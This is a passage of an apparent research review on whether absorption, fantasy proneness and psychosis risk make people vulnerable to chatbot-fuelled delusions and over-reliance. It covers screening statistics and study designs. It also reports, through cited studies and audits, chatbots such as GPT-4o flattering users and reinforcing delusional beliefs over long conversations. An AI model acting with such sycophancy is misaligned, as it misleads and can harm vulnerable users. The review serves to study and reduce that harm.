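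Real survey data could easily make absorption look like a risk factor even if it had no effect of its own. In Buck and Maheux's survey, psychosis risk correlated at .40 with delusion-like experiences of AI. If absorption also correlated at .40 with psychosis risk, that overlap alone would produce a correlation of .16 (.40 × .40) between absorption and those experiences. In a survey of 846 users, that would be highly statistically significant. The real correlation between absorption and psychosis risk might be lower than .40, since the risk score counts distress and many absorptive experiences are pleasant.

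An effect of absorption could also be mistaken for an effect of psychosis risk. With a correlation of .40 and normally distributed scores, Buck and Maheux's elevated-risk group would average about two thirds of a standard deviation higher in absorption than the low-risk group. Some of its members might then see a chatbot as a friend because they are absorptive rather than because they are at risk of psychosis.

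### What a study would have to hold constant

Psychosis risk is the most important variable to hold constant. Researchers should measure it before people begin using chatbots heavily, and use the full score. If they only split people at a score of 20, they would treat someone scoring 21 the same as someone scoring 60, and could still mistake the effects of different levels of psychosis risk within that group for effects of absorption.

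Studies of absorption and chatbot risk would need to account for earlier diagnoses (especially bipolar disorder), family history, drug use, loneliness, belief that the boundary between mind and world is porous, and age. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at these ages, so some of these users would become ill while using a chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

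Controlling for every other variable would be a mistake, however, because absorption may do harm partly through longer use and lost sleep, and also through psychosis risk if the third line of the diagram is right. A single survey can't distinguish that line from the first. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure absorption and symptoms several times, starting before heavy use, and see which changes first.

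Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could help show whether symptoms came before heavy chatbot use. The records would not normally include an absorption score, so the researchers would have to give an absorption questionnaire to the patients and to chatbot users who never became ill.

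## Which users come to over-rely on chatbots

Most people who rely too much on a chatbot probably never develop anything close to a delusion. An accountant might copy a wrong tax rule from one, or a student might spend every evening talking to one instead of to her friends. The evidence suggests that different traits predict over-reliance on chatbots for advice and for company, and that absorption is more likely to matter for company.

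### Measuring reliance on advice and on company

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-item questionnaire that separately measures two kinds of dependency on large language models. In the study, 526 people in the UK rated 26 statements about depending on a model, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Their answers supported keeping 12 of the statements, in two sets of six. One set measures *instrumental dependency*, which means relying on the model for decisions and mental work. The other measures *relationship dependency*, which means treating the model as a companion, or as something socially meaningful or sentient.

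A high dependency score doesn't establish over-reliance, and Yankouskaya and colleagues stress that dependency isn't necessarily dysfunctional. Suppose two programmers consult a chatbot about everything. One accepts 90% of its correct suggestions and 10% of its wrong ones, while the other accepts 90% of both. They might get the same score for instrumental dependency, but only the second relies on the chatbot too much. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which suggestions are wrong and observe how often each programmer accepts them.

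The relationship score partly reflects whether users see the model as sentient. If absorptive people score higher, it might only be because they see more of a mind in chatbots, not because they need them more.

Reliance on advice can also outlast the conversation. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases in which a person adopts a belief because of what a chatbot wrote, acts on it, and continues to reason and act in line with it. Someone who changes a quiz answer on a chatbot's advice and then forgets about it has not offloaded a belief in this sense, but laboratory tasks mostly measure this kind of brief reliance. Helen would have offloaded a belief if she left her job because the ghost in her story told her to and then planned her life around that decision.

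### Seeing a mind does not make people take advice

People who see a mind in a chatbot would presumably trust it more. If so, absorption could lead to bad decisions by making the chatbot seem more alive. Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see more of a mind in a chatbot trust it more, in a preregistered experiment with the 410 Americans whose ratings of ChatGPT's mental states appear above.

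Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. The advice differed from the participant's answer on 39% of questions, and participants switched to the advised answer in 58% of those cases.

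Switching to the advice barely changed participants' accuracy, which was 62.7% before they saw the advice and 63.1% after. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, so when it disagreed with a participant, each was right in about half of cases. Because switching did little harm on average, the task measures willingness to take advice more than over-reliance.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice. A rating 10 points higher on a 100-point scale was associated with switching answers roughly 3 percentage points more often. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not take more advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−.10), and the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. People who attributed more *experience* to ChatGPT, such as fear or happiness, took slightly less advice. Colombatto and colleagues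 suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased.

People who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported trusting its advice more in general (*r* = .25), but they didn't follow it more. Measuring only reported trust would have given the wrong idea of their behaviour. Similarly, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice.

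These results undermine the idea that absorption leads to bad decisions by making a chatbot seem more alive. But the researchers acknowledge that a chatbot's apparent feelings may matter more when someone asks whether to leave a husband. The experiment also didn't change how people saw ChatGPT, so it can't show what would happen if someone came to see ChatGPT as conscious.

### Sycophancy and the wish to return

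*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, comes closest to testing whether personality changes the effect of sycophancy on reliance. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read a reply to someone else's dilemma and imagined the dilemma was their own. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

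"Dependence" in the title means that people trusted the source of the reply more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversation, willingness to return was 0.61 points (about 13%) higher on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot. Trust in its competence rose by 8% and trust in its integrity by 9%. These are intentions after a single conversation, and the study did not measure whether participants came back or struggled to stop.

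The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" and included no neutral version, so some people may have been avoiding a scolding.

Neither personality nor any other trait the researchers tested significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on trust or on willingness to return. This is weak evidence about absorption. The paper's 2025 preprint describes the personality test as a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, with about two items per trait. None of the five traits is absorption, and openness only partly overlaps with it.

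The experiments were also too small to rule out sizeable differences in the effect between people. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.61-point effect runs from 0.33 to 0.88. With that much uncertainty, a one-standard-deviation difference in a trait would have to change the effect by about 0.28 points, nearly half its average size, to reach statistical significance.

Two factors did change how far sycophancy influenced people's *judgements*. In one experiment, sycophancy did more to convince people they were in the right if they had a positive attitude to AI. In another, it had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, both in convincing them they were right and in making them less willing to make amends. Participants judged objectivity after reading the reply, so agreement may have made the adviser look objective. Even so, the result fits the man who trusts his chatbot's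 praise because he regards it as a calculator, and he need not be absorptive.

Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgements just as much. As with the questions about populations, people's stated trust in an adviser was a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

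### Daydreamers and escapist roleplay

Fantasy has a clearer connection with company than with advice. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own use of chatbots as addictive. The researchers searched 14 forums for material from ChatGPT's release up to April 2025, and three coders sorted what they found. They could assign 224 entries to a type:

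- **Escapist roleplay (125 entries):** the user becomes immersed in a fictional world and often prefers it to real life.
- **Pseudosocial companion (86):** the user becomes attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend, partner or therapist.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole (13):** the user compulsively asks one question after another.

The "genie" is a chatbot's ability to give users almost exactly what they want for very little effort. One person couldn't stop thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had begun.

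In 22 entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which causes distress or disrupts life. Shen and colleagues associate it with escapist roleplay. One user had long struggled with it before downloading Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. They then found a chatbot modelled on a public figure they already fantasized about, and their daydreams became much more intense. Another user built a chatbot version of a celebrity crush and gave it the celebrity's voice.

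These accounts are the closest we have to evidence about fantasy proneness and reliance. In the first, the fantasy life clearly came before the chatbot, as it did for Alice, the patient whose demon stories turned into a psychosis. The accounts also suggest that a chatbot gives someone who can already daydream for hours without one a character who answers in a recognizable voice, with lines the daydreamer didn't have to invent.

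The 22 entries can't show that daydreamers are at greater risk. Even if all of them belonged to the roleplay group, they would make up only 18% of it, and nobody knows how many contented roleplayers would also mention maladaptive daydreaming. People who feel addicted are more likely to post in such forums, and those who already have one compulsive habit may be quicker to recognize another. The coders were computer scientists, not clinicians, and worked from what people wrote. Maladaptive daydreaming is also a rough stand-in for fantasy proneness.

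Among the design features that people blamed, Shen and colleagues link agreeableness, the one closest to sycophancy, with the companion type, where users wrote of constant validation. They link escapist roleplay with customization and the option of running several chats at once. This fits the suggestion that absorption may matter more when a chatbot elaborates on a user's ideas than when it offers praise. If so, making a chatbot blunter would do little to help roleplayers if its stories were still gripping.

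What helped people stop also differed by type, though the numbers are tiny. Substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or roleplaying with other people helped in 18 of 19 entries, most of them from roleplayers. Making real connections helped all four companion users who rated it but none of the three roleplayers, so many roleplayers may have been missing storytelling more than friendship.

### Romantic fantasy

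The only statistical evidence on a fantasy trait comes from *Understanding Human-Chatbot Romance* (Ebner and Szczuka, 2025), a survey of 92 people in romantic relationships with chatbots. Romantic fantasy was the strongest predictor of how intense the relationship was. Anthropomorphism and avoidant attachment (discomfort with closeness) also contributed. Loneliness, sexual fantasy and the other factors measured did not significantly predict intensity.

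RC Trust's *falling for code was not the plan* (2026) describes interviews by the centre's researchers with 15 people, who had to provide screenshots showing a long-term romantic relationship with a chatbot. Some described imagining everyday scenes with their partner, or a more human version of it, to make up for what the technology couldn't do. Some also described the pain of realizing that the relationship could never exist in the physical world, so they evidently knew they were talking to a chatbot.

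Romantic fantasy is narrower than fantasy proneness, and someone might fantasize about romance constantly without engaging in other make-believe or feeling imagined sensations. An intense relationship may also cause the fantasies rather than result from them, since people in love tend to daydream about their partners. Even an intense relationship does not necessarily mean over-reliance, because a devoted user may be happy, employed and on good terms with her friends.

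### Loneliness, anxiety and small social networks

Loneliness is the usual explanation for attachment to a chatbot, so it is surprising that it did not predict intensity. The sample of 92 people may have been too small to detect a link, since a correlation below about .2 would not be statistically significant. It may also matter that everyone in the sample already had a chatbot partner. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier research in which loneliness and isolation were among the main reasons people turned to AI companions. Loneliness could lead people to start such a relationship, while fantasy influences how deep it becomes.

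Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it. Overall, 11.8% gave that reason, and a network one standard deviation smaller was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points. Network size was not clearly linked to how intensively people used the app.

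Attachment anxiety, a lasting fear of rejection or abandonment, may be more important. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 504 Chinese adults by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut back, partly because they formed stronger emotional bonds with the AI. The link between anxiety and problematic use was significant only among people inclined to see AI as humanlike.

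That is moderation of the link between anxiety and problematic use, not of the effect of sycophancy. The two forms of over-reliance also need separate studies, because people who tend to see AI as humanlike depend on it more for company, but people who saw consciousness in ChatGPT did not take more of its advice. All of these surveys were taken at a single point in time, so the dependence may come first and lead people to see the chatbot as more human.

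| Trait or circumstance | Outcome | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeing intelligence in ChatGPT** | Taking its advice | About 3 percentage points more per 10 points | Colombatto and colleagues |
| **Seeing consciousness in ChatGPT** | Taking its advice | *r* = −.10 | Colombatto and colleagues |
| **Romantic fantasy** | Intensity of a chatbot romance | Strongest predictor tested | Ebner and Szczuka |
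| **Loneliness** | Intensity of a chatbot romance | Not significant | Ebner and Szczuka |
| **Attachment anxiety** | Problematic use | Significant only with a strong tendency to anthropomorphize | Petrova |
| **Smaller social network** | Companionship as main use | About 3 percentage points per standard deviation | Zhang and colleagues |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the outcomes and samples differ. To find out whether fantasy matters more than anxiety or loneliness, researchers would need to measure all three in the same people, including people who have never wanted a chatbot companion.

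### How to test absorption directly

As with mind attribution, no published study appears to have tested whether any of the three traits predicts reliance on chatbots, though this is less certain for hypnotic suggestibility. In a related area, *Measuring Immersion, Involvement, and Attention Focusing Tendencies in the Mediated Environment* used the absorption scale alongside an 18-item questionnaire about getting lost in books, films and computer games, but not chatbots.

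An inexpensive first study could measure absorption, attachment anxiety and loneliness in one survey, then weeks later give the same people LLM-D12 and an advice task in which the chatbot is sometimes clearly wrong. Existing evidence suggests that absorption would predict relationship dependency modestly and acceptance of wrong answers hardly at all. If it predicted both equally well, the distinction between using chatbots for company and using them for advice would matter less than it now seems to.

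### When absorbed roleplay is only fiction

Much of the apparent attachment on companion apps may be a kind of genre fiction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that 63% of popular chatbots on Character.AI had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user. About a quarter involved a power imbalance, a familiar device in romance novels. Readers who enjoy a story about an obsessive mafia boss usually don't want a real relationship with one, and there is no reason to assume that roleplayers do.

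Some users behave more like writers than dependants. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* describes people who use chatbots to get past writer's block or extend fan fiction, and who complain when a character turns sexual too soon and spoils a carefully built plot. Users who complain about this are still judging the chatbot's output. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* also accepts that some talk of chatbots' minds is harmless fun or roleplay, but warns that many users may mean it.

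Heavy use alone is a poor sign of harm. In the Character.AI survey, people who used the app more intensively reported higher well-being on average. Well-being was lower among those who used it mainly for companionship (by 0.48 on a standardized scale), and the gap was wider when they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Unhappy people may seek out companionship, so the survey doesn't show that using the chatbot this way made them worse off.

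Using a chatbot for fiction is hard to separate from using it for company, though. Of the people who shared their chats and said they used Character.AI mainly for entertainment, about four in five had also sought emotional support in their conversations. Asking users only for their main purpose would miss this second use.

Shen and colleagues cite critics of the idea of "chatbot addiction" who argue that there is too little evidence of real impairment. The Reddit accounts are only partial evidence against this view. Of the 197 entries that reported any symptom, 63 (32%) described conflict with work, school or other parts of life, and 45 (23%) described failed attempts to cut down. These problems are better signs of over-reliance than hours of use or depth of immersion. A user who spends three hours every evening writing ghost stories with a chatbot, but sleeps well and still sees her friends,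 has an absorbing hobby. She relies on the chatbot too much if she has tried several times to stop because she keeps missing work, even if she never believes the ghost is real.

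## Whether a questionnaire could identify users at risk

The absorption scale has only 34 true-or-false statements, so a chatbot company could give it to every new user and treat high scorers more cautiously. Nobody has shown that this would protect anyone. Researchers would first have to find that absorption, measured before heavy chatbot use begins, predicts who later comes to harm. The score would also have to improve on predictions from what clinicians can already ask about, including psychosis risk, mood disorder, sleep and loneliness.

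A screening score can predict harm without measuring its cause. In the invented example where absorptive users had 44% more delusions, absorption had no effect, but an absorption score would still have predicted harm. A psychosis-risk questionnaire would have predicted it better, and adding the absorption score would not have improved that prediction.

A study that measured all of this before heavy use began would have to be very large. If 700 users in every million came to harm, following 100,000 people would yield only about 70 cases. A smaller experiment could at least test the moderation claim, that the same sycophancy affects absorptive people more than others.

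### A direct test on a harmless question

No ethical researcher would try to make people delusional, so the experiment would need beliefs that don't matter. The number game that Batista and Griffiths used is a good model, because a player who becomes sure of the wrong rule loses nothing. A full test could go like this:

1. Participants complete the absorption, fantasy and phenomenological control scales in what looks like an unrelated survey. They also answer questions about psychosis risk, mood, sleep and loneliness.
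2. Weeks later, they guess the answer to a harmless puzzle and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. A computer randomly assigns them to a more sycophantic chatbot, a less sycophantic one or no chatbot.
4. They rate their confidence again. A few days later, they report how often they have thought about the puzzle and whether they asked anyone else about it.
5. The researchers explain the deception, give the right answer and check that confidence in the wrong one has fallen.

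The later questions matter because many people hold odd beliefs. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which conviction, preoccupation and distress distinguished clinical delusions better than the presence of an odd belief did.

The analysis of the two chatbot groups would fit this equation:

*change in confidence = a + b × chatbot + c × absorption + d × (chatbot × absorption)*

Here *chatbot* is 1 for the more sycophantic version and 0 for the other, and *absorption* is the number of standard deviations above or below average. Under the moderation claim, *d* is positive. If *b* were 5 and *d* were 2, sycophancy would add 5 points of confidence for someone of average absorption, 7 for someone one standard deviation above average and 3 for someone one below. To show that psychosis risk doesn't explain the difference, researchers would have to include *chatbot × psychosis risk* as well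 as psychosis risk itself.

Participants should also rate how sycophantic their chatbot seemed. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of deliberately sycophantic and unsycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, so researchers can use the scale to confirm that the two versions differ. It could also show whether absorptive people notice flattery less.

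The group without a chatbot is included because of a surprising result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing and sharing money. They said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none before choosing. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not push the two sides further apart than having no chatbot did.

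Without the third group, researchers might find that the more sycophantic chatbot was worse than the less sycophantic one and wrongly conclude that it was also worse than no chatbot. The results come from single decisions rather than weeks of conversation about one idea, so they provide little evidence about delusional spirals.

Comparing only the people who finish a study could also mislead if absorptive people stay in gripping conversations that others abandon. Dropout was uneven in the number game, where final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of people who saw random examples but only 1.8% of those whose examples confirmed their guess.

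### Why a difference between people takes so many participants

An experiment big enough to show that sycophancy affects people can be far too small to show that it affects some people more. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. Suppose *N* people are split evenly between two chatbots and between a more and a less absorptive half, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard errors, which measure how far estimates typically stray by chance, are:

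- **Average effect of sycophancy:** 2*σ* ÷ √*N*
- **Difference between the two halves' effects:** 4*σ* ÷ √*N*

The second standard error is twice as large because it comes from comparing four groups of *N*/4 people instead of two groups of *N*/2. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 times its standard error.

If sycophancy raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations on average, detecting the effect takes (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.2)² = 784 people. If the effect is 0.25 in the more absorptive half and 0.15 in the less absorptive half, detecting the 0.1 difference takes (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.1)² = 12,544 people, 16 times as many. A larger difference would take fewer people to detect.

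| Effect in less absorptive half | Effect in more absorptive half | Difference | People needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **0.15** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 12,544 |
| **0.10** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3,136 |
| **0.00** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 784 |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* includes a live-chat experiment with 800 people. On these assumptions, that would be enough people to test the extreme claim that sycophancy influences only the more absorptive half, but far too few to test the modest difference in the first row. An experiment with 784 people would have only a 10% chance of detecting that difference, and if it did, its estimate would on average be more than three times the true difference.

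Psychologists often run studies that are too small to detect interactions reliably. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent studies and found that the median chance of detecting a typical interaction was 18%. A small experiment that finds no moderation by absorption would therefore be only weak evidence that highly absorptive users face no greater risk.

Using people's full absorption scores, instead of dividing people into high and low scorers, would cut the number of participants needed from 12,544 to about 8,000, provided that scores follow a bell curve and the effect rises steadily with the score. Researchers could also reduce the number by having each person talk to both chatbots about different puzzles, but someone who has just used the blunter chatbot may notice the other one's flattery more.

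### A hypothetical million users

Even a trait that clearly predicts harm can be a poor screening tool when harm is rare. Suppose 700 of a million users are affected. This rate matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, which is used here only for scale because it doesn't count people harmed by ChatGPT. Suppose also that users in the top tenth for absorption have three times the risk of everyone else, and that the company flags all of them.

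If the others' risk is *r*, then 900,000*r* + 100,000 × 3*r* = 700, so *r* is about 0.058%. The top tenth's risk is three times that, or 0.175%.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 175 | 99,825 | 100,000 |
| **Not flagged** | 525 | 899,475 | 900,000 |

The company would flag a quarter of the affected users, but only about one in 570 of the people it flagged would be affected. Even if the top tenth had nine times the others' risk, the company would flag 350 of the 700 affected users, along with 99,650 people who were not affected.

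Whether 99,825 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a gentle reminder to take breaks prevented a fifth of cases, sending it to the flagged users would prevent 35 and sending it to everyone would prevent 140. A measure mild enough to impose on that many people who don't need it is probably mild enough for everybody, in which case the questionnaire is unnecessary. Screening makes more sense for something expensive, such as an appointment with a psychiatrist, but then false alarms are expensive too.

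### What psychosis-risk questionnaires can detect

No existing screener has been shown to predict harm from chatbots, but some have better evidence behind them than others.

| Possible screener | What researchers have compared it with |
|---|---|
| **Absorption scale** | Other traits, response to hypnosis and unusual experiences |
| **Psychosis-risk questionnaires** | Clinical interviews, and rarely later illness |
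| **Clinicians' questions about chatbot use** | Nothing yet |
| **Signals in the conversation** | Human readers' labels for the same messages |

Psychosis-risk questionnaires, unlike the absorption scale, have recommended cut-offs. Researchers usually test whether these questionnaires pick out the people a trained interviewer judges to be at clinical high risk. That is much easier than predicting illness. According to *Longitudinal and cross-sectional validation of the WERCAP screen for assessing psychosis risk*, only 15–30% of people at clinical high risk go on to develop a psychotic disorder.

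The 16-item version of the Prodromal Questionnaire is slightly shorter than the one that put 28% of Buck and Maheux's young adults at elevated risk of psychosis. In a Dutch study of 420 young people seeking mental health care, it flagged 87% of those at high risk and correctly did not flag 87% of the rest. Yet only 44% of the people it flagged were actually at high risk, according to *Symptom Overlap and Screening for Symptoms of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Psychosis Risk*. In the general community, where about 1.7% of people may be at high risk, the same accuracy would mean that only about 10% of those flagged were at high risk.

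The questionnaire may also be less accurate outside clinics. Loch, Ara and colleagues (2025), in *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis*, tested it on 218 people in São Paulo who were not seeking help. At the best cut-off, it again identified 87% of those at high risk but also flagged 46% of the others. The second figure is probably inflated, because 99 of the 143 people in the comparison group were selected for scoring high on a first screening.

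Some high scores may reflect unusual but healthy experience. *Addressing the elephant in the screening room* makes this point about items that many people in the general population endorse. Basic, Begeer and Ziermans (2026), in *Evaluating the Prodromal Questionnaire-16 for Screening and Prediction of Psychosis*, found that 34% of 1,686 autistic adults scored above the usual cut-off. Of the 361 participants they followed for about a year, five reported a new psychotic diagnosis. All five had scored above the cut-off, but about 97% of the high scorers reported no such diagnosis. Absorptive people might also score high for harmless reasons, since nine of the 16 items concern unusual perceptions.

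A newer tool, the Psychosis Polyrisk Score, covers a person's history and circumstances, such as childhood trauma, migration and cannabis use. Stefanelli, Oliver and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score*, tested it on 1,642 people at high risk of psychosis and 519 others. If one person were picked at random from each group, the high-risk person would score higher 78% of the time. An expanded version that also covers loneliness raised this to 88%, but it still needs testing on an independent sample. Neither version has yet been tested for whether it predicts who later becomes psychotic.

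This kind of figure would suit a study of absorption. Researchers could use psychosis risk, mood, sleep and loneliness to predict harm, then add absorption and see whether the percentage rises among people whose data they hadn't used to build the prediction.

### What clinicians ask about chatbot use

A clinician can ask how a patient is using AI now and how it is affecting them, which no trait score measures. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) provides an interview guide with five topics: which AI tools the patient uses, why, how attached they are, whether AI has influenced their beliefs or safety, and how it affects daily life. The suggested questions include "What is it like when you are unable to use AI?" and one about whether AI has responded to the patient's beliefs differently from how other people have.

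Hudon and colleagues state that their guide is not a screening, diagnostic or risk-prediction tool. They drew its topics from the literature and have not yet validated them. They don't want clinicians to treat chatbot use as a symptom, and they advise adjusting the depth of questioning to the patient.

Other clinicians suggest more specific questions. Olisaeloka and colleagues would ask how much the patient trusts the chatbot and sees it as human, and whether use clusters around sleepless nights, intoxication or acute stress. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* adds the question of whether the chatbot is displacing other people. A clinician would want to know this even if the patient began withdrawing from friends before using the chatbot.

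Patients may admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it, as *The Parallel Consultation* describes in some reported cases. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that clinicians and patients look at excerpts of the chats together. For patients who are acutely psychotic, Shah and Morrin propose discussing a "digital safety care plan" that temporarily restricts access to chatbots. Neither measure requires knowing how absorptive the patient is.

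### Signals in the conversation itself

The other source of evidence is the user's conversation with the chatbot, which might show rising certainty, increasing use at night, and fewer mentions of friends. Hudon and Stip list prolonged, night-time and solitary use among likely risk factors, but these proposed factors have not been tested as predictors.

These signals may come late, but they have a clear advantage over a trait score because they concern what is going wrong at the time. In the base-rate example, the absorption score would put a contented novelist in the same group as a man who hasn't slept for three nights and thinks he has discovered a new force of nature. The man's messages might easily distinguish him from the novelist.

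Each signal also has innocent explanations. A nurse on night shifts might talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m., and a student might become more confident in a proof because it is correct. Rising conviction would be more worrying if the user had also stopped accepting corrections or checking their ideas with other people.

Moore and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to label such messages. Agreement between the labelling model and the researchers was .57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the .61 among the researchers. But the team says it aimed to describe conversations, not to detect delusional ones. It also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell from its results how often the same labels would fit messages from people who are well.

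### Objections to screening for a trait

Stigma is the most obvious objection. Someone told that her imagination puts her at risk of delusions may start to worry about experiences she used to enjoy. In the hypothetical example, that worry would be needless for 99,825 of the 100,000 people flagged. Loch and colleagues raise the same concern about psychosis screening, where a false alarm can leave people afraid of an illness they will never have. A company could truthfully describe absorption as an ordinary trait, but that would be hard to reconcile with treating it as a warning sign.

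Privacy is a bigger problem if companies infer traits from chats instead of asking, because users can't decline an inference as easily as a questionnaire. An inference drawn from a user's ghost stories, prayers and messages about her late mother could also expose her religion or mental health. Anonymous research on chats is easier to defend than a permanent score attached to an account.

A company that restricted high scorers would disproportionately affect devout people, because absorptive people report more contact with gods and spirits. It would also restrict many writers and artists. Most of the people restricted in these groups would have come to no harm. Dropping the statements about sensing presences from the questionnaire would reduce the problem but not remove it.

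Anyone who wants to influence susceptible people could also misuse a score that identifies them. A companion app could suggest sensations of warmth or touch to users who score high on phenomenological control, or offer endless stories to absorptive users who are likely to keep paying. This danger is easy to overstate, since hypnotic suggestibility is not the same as gullibility. But nobody has shown that suggestibility scores help protect users, so companies have no need to hold them.

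Voluntary self-assessment would answer several of these objections. A person could complete the questionnaire on her own device, read some advice and delete the result. She might learn that she tends to lose track of time and decide to discuss big ideas with a friend before acting on them. However, a lower score could falsely reassure people, because three quarters of the affected users in the hypothetical example scored outside the top tenth. People already deep in a delusional spiral are also unlikely to look for such a test.

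Using the scale only in clinics would keep answers confidential and let a professional follow up on worrying ones. False alarms would probably be less of a problem, because a larger share of the people tested would be at risk. But this would miss previously healthy users who never see a clinician, the group in which absorption might explain the most about risk. For patients who do come in, questions about sleep, mood and current chatbot use are more urgent, and clinicians can ask them before the absorption scale is validated.

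## What changes to chatbots could prevent

Changing the chatbot could protect absorptive users without anyone having to identify them. A spiral requires agreeable replies, a user who treats them as independent evidence, and enough time for the effect to build up. Developers can try to change all three, but most tests so far have measured only how chatbots reply, not whether users end up with fewer false beliefs.

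### Training models to agree less

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who could drift into delusional thinking if the chatbot led there, but shouldn't start the drift. The 14 opening messages covered topics such as vaccine contracts, weather control and lifts that seemed to stop wherever the user was thinking of. Each conversation lasted 20 turns.

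The researchers ran every conversation twice. They used the ChatGPT website, where assistants pasted in the messages by hand, and the API, which lets software use a model directly. Most researchers test models through the API because it is easier to automate, but most people use the website or app. Two research assistants checked each reply for eight behaviours and rated every instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table shows the average total rating per turn.

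| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **All negative behaviours** | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| **Delusion reinforcement** | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| **Sycophancy** | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| **All positive behaviours** | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| **Pushback** | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

On the website, GPT-5 fed delusions much less than GPT-4o, scoring less than a third as high for negative behaviours, but its score for pushback was only slightly higher. The paper describes GPT-5's sycophancy score of 0.78 as nearly one instance per turn. The number of instances must be lower if any were moderate or strong, because those count two or three times towards the score.

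GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than on the website, so API tests can misrepresent what users see. Results can also go out of date quickly. In the same API test, GPT-5's negative behaviours outweighed its positive ones about tenfold in August 2025, but by October the positive ones outweighed the negative.

The two assistants often disagreed, and their ratings correlated at only .41 overall. The correlation was .68 for referrals to outside help, but .21 for sycophancy and .09 for harmful advice. Each assistant agreed more with GPT-5, which graded the same replies, than with the other assistant. The main results held regardless of who did the grading, so the broad comparison is more reliable than the score for any one behaviour.

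*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2026, found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in replies to single messages. Elaine Shen, Fadi Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages without them. In August 2025 they sent each message once to GPT-4o, the paid version of GPT-5 and the free version of ChatGPT. Clinicians who didn't know which version had replied rated how appropriate each reply was.

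Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* that the odds of a worse rating for the free version's replies were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for matched ordinary ones. With paid GPT-5, they were about 8 times as high. Both figures compare the two kinds of message, not the two versions of ChatGPT. The 26 is also an odds ratio, so it overstates how many times more often psychotic messages received poor replies. For example, if 5% of ordinary messages received a poor reply, 58% of psychotic ones would, which is about 12 times as many.

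The audit may explain why the two studies' findings on GPT-5 differ. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar extent in the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation, so a test of single messages would miss the difference.

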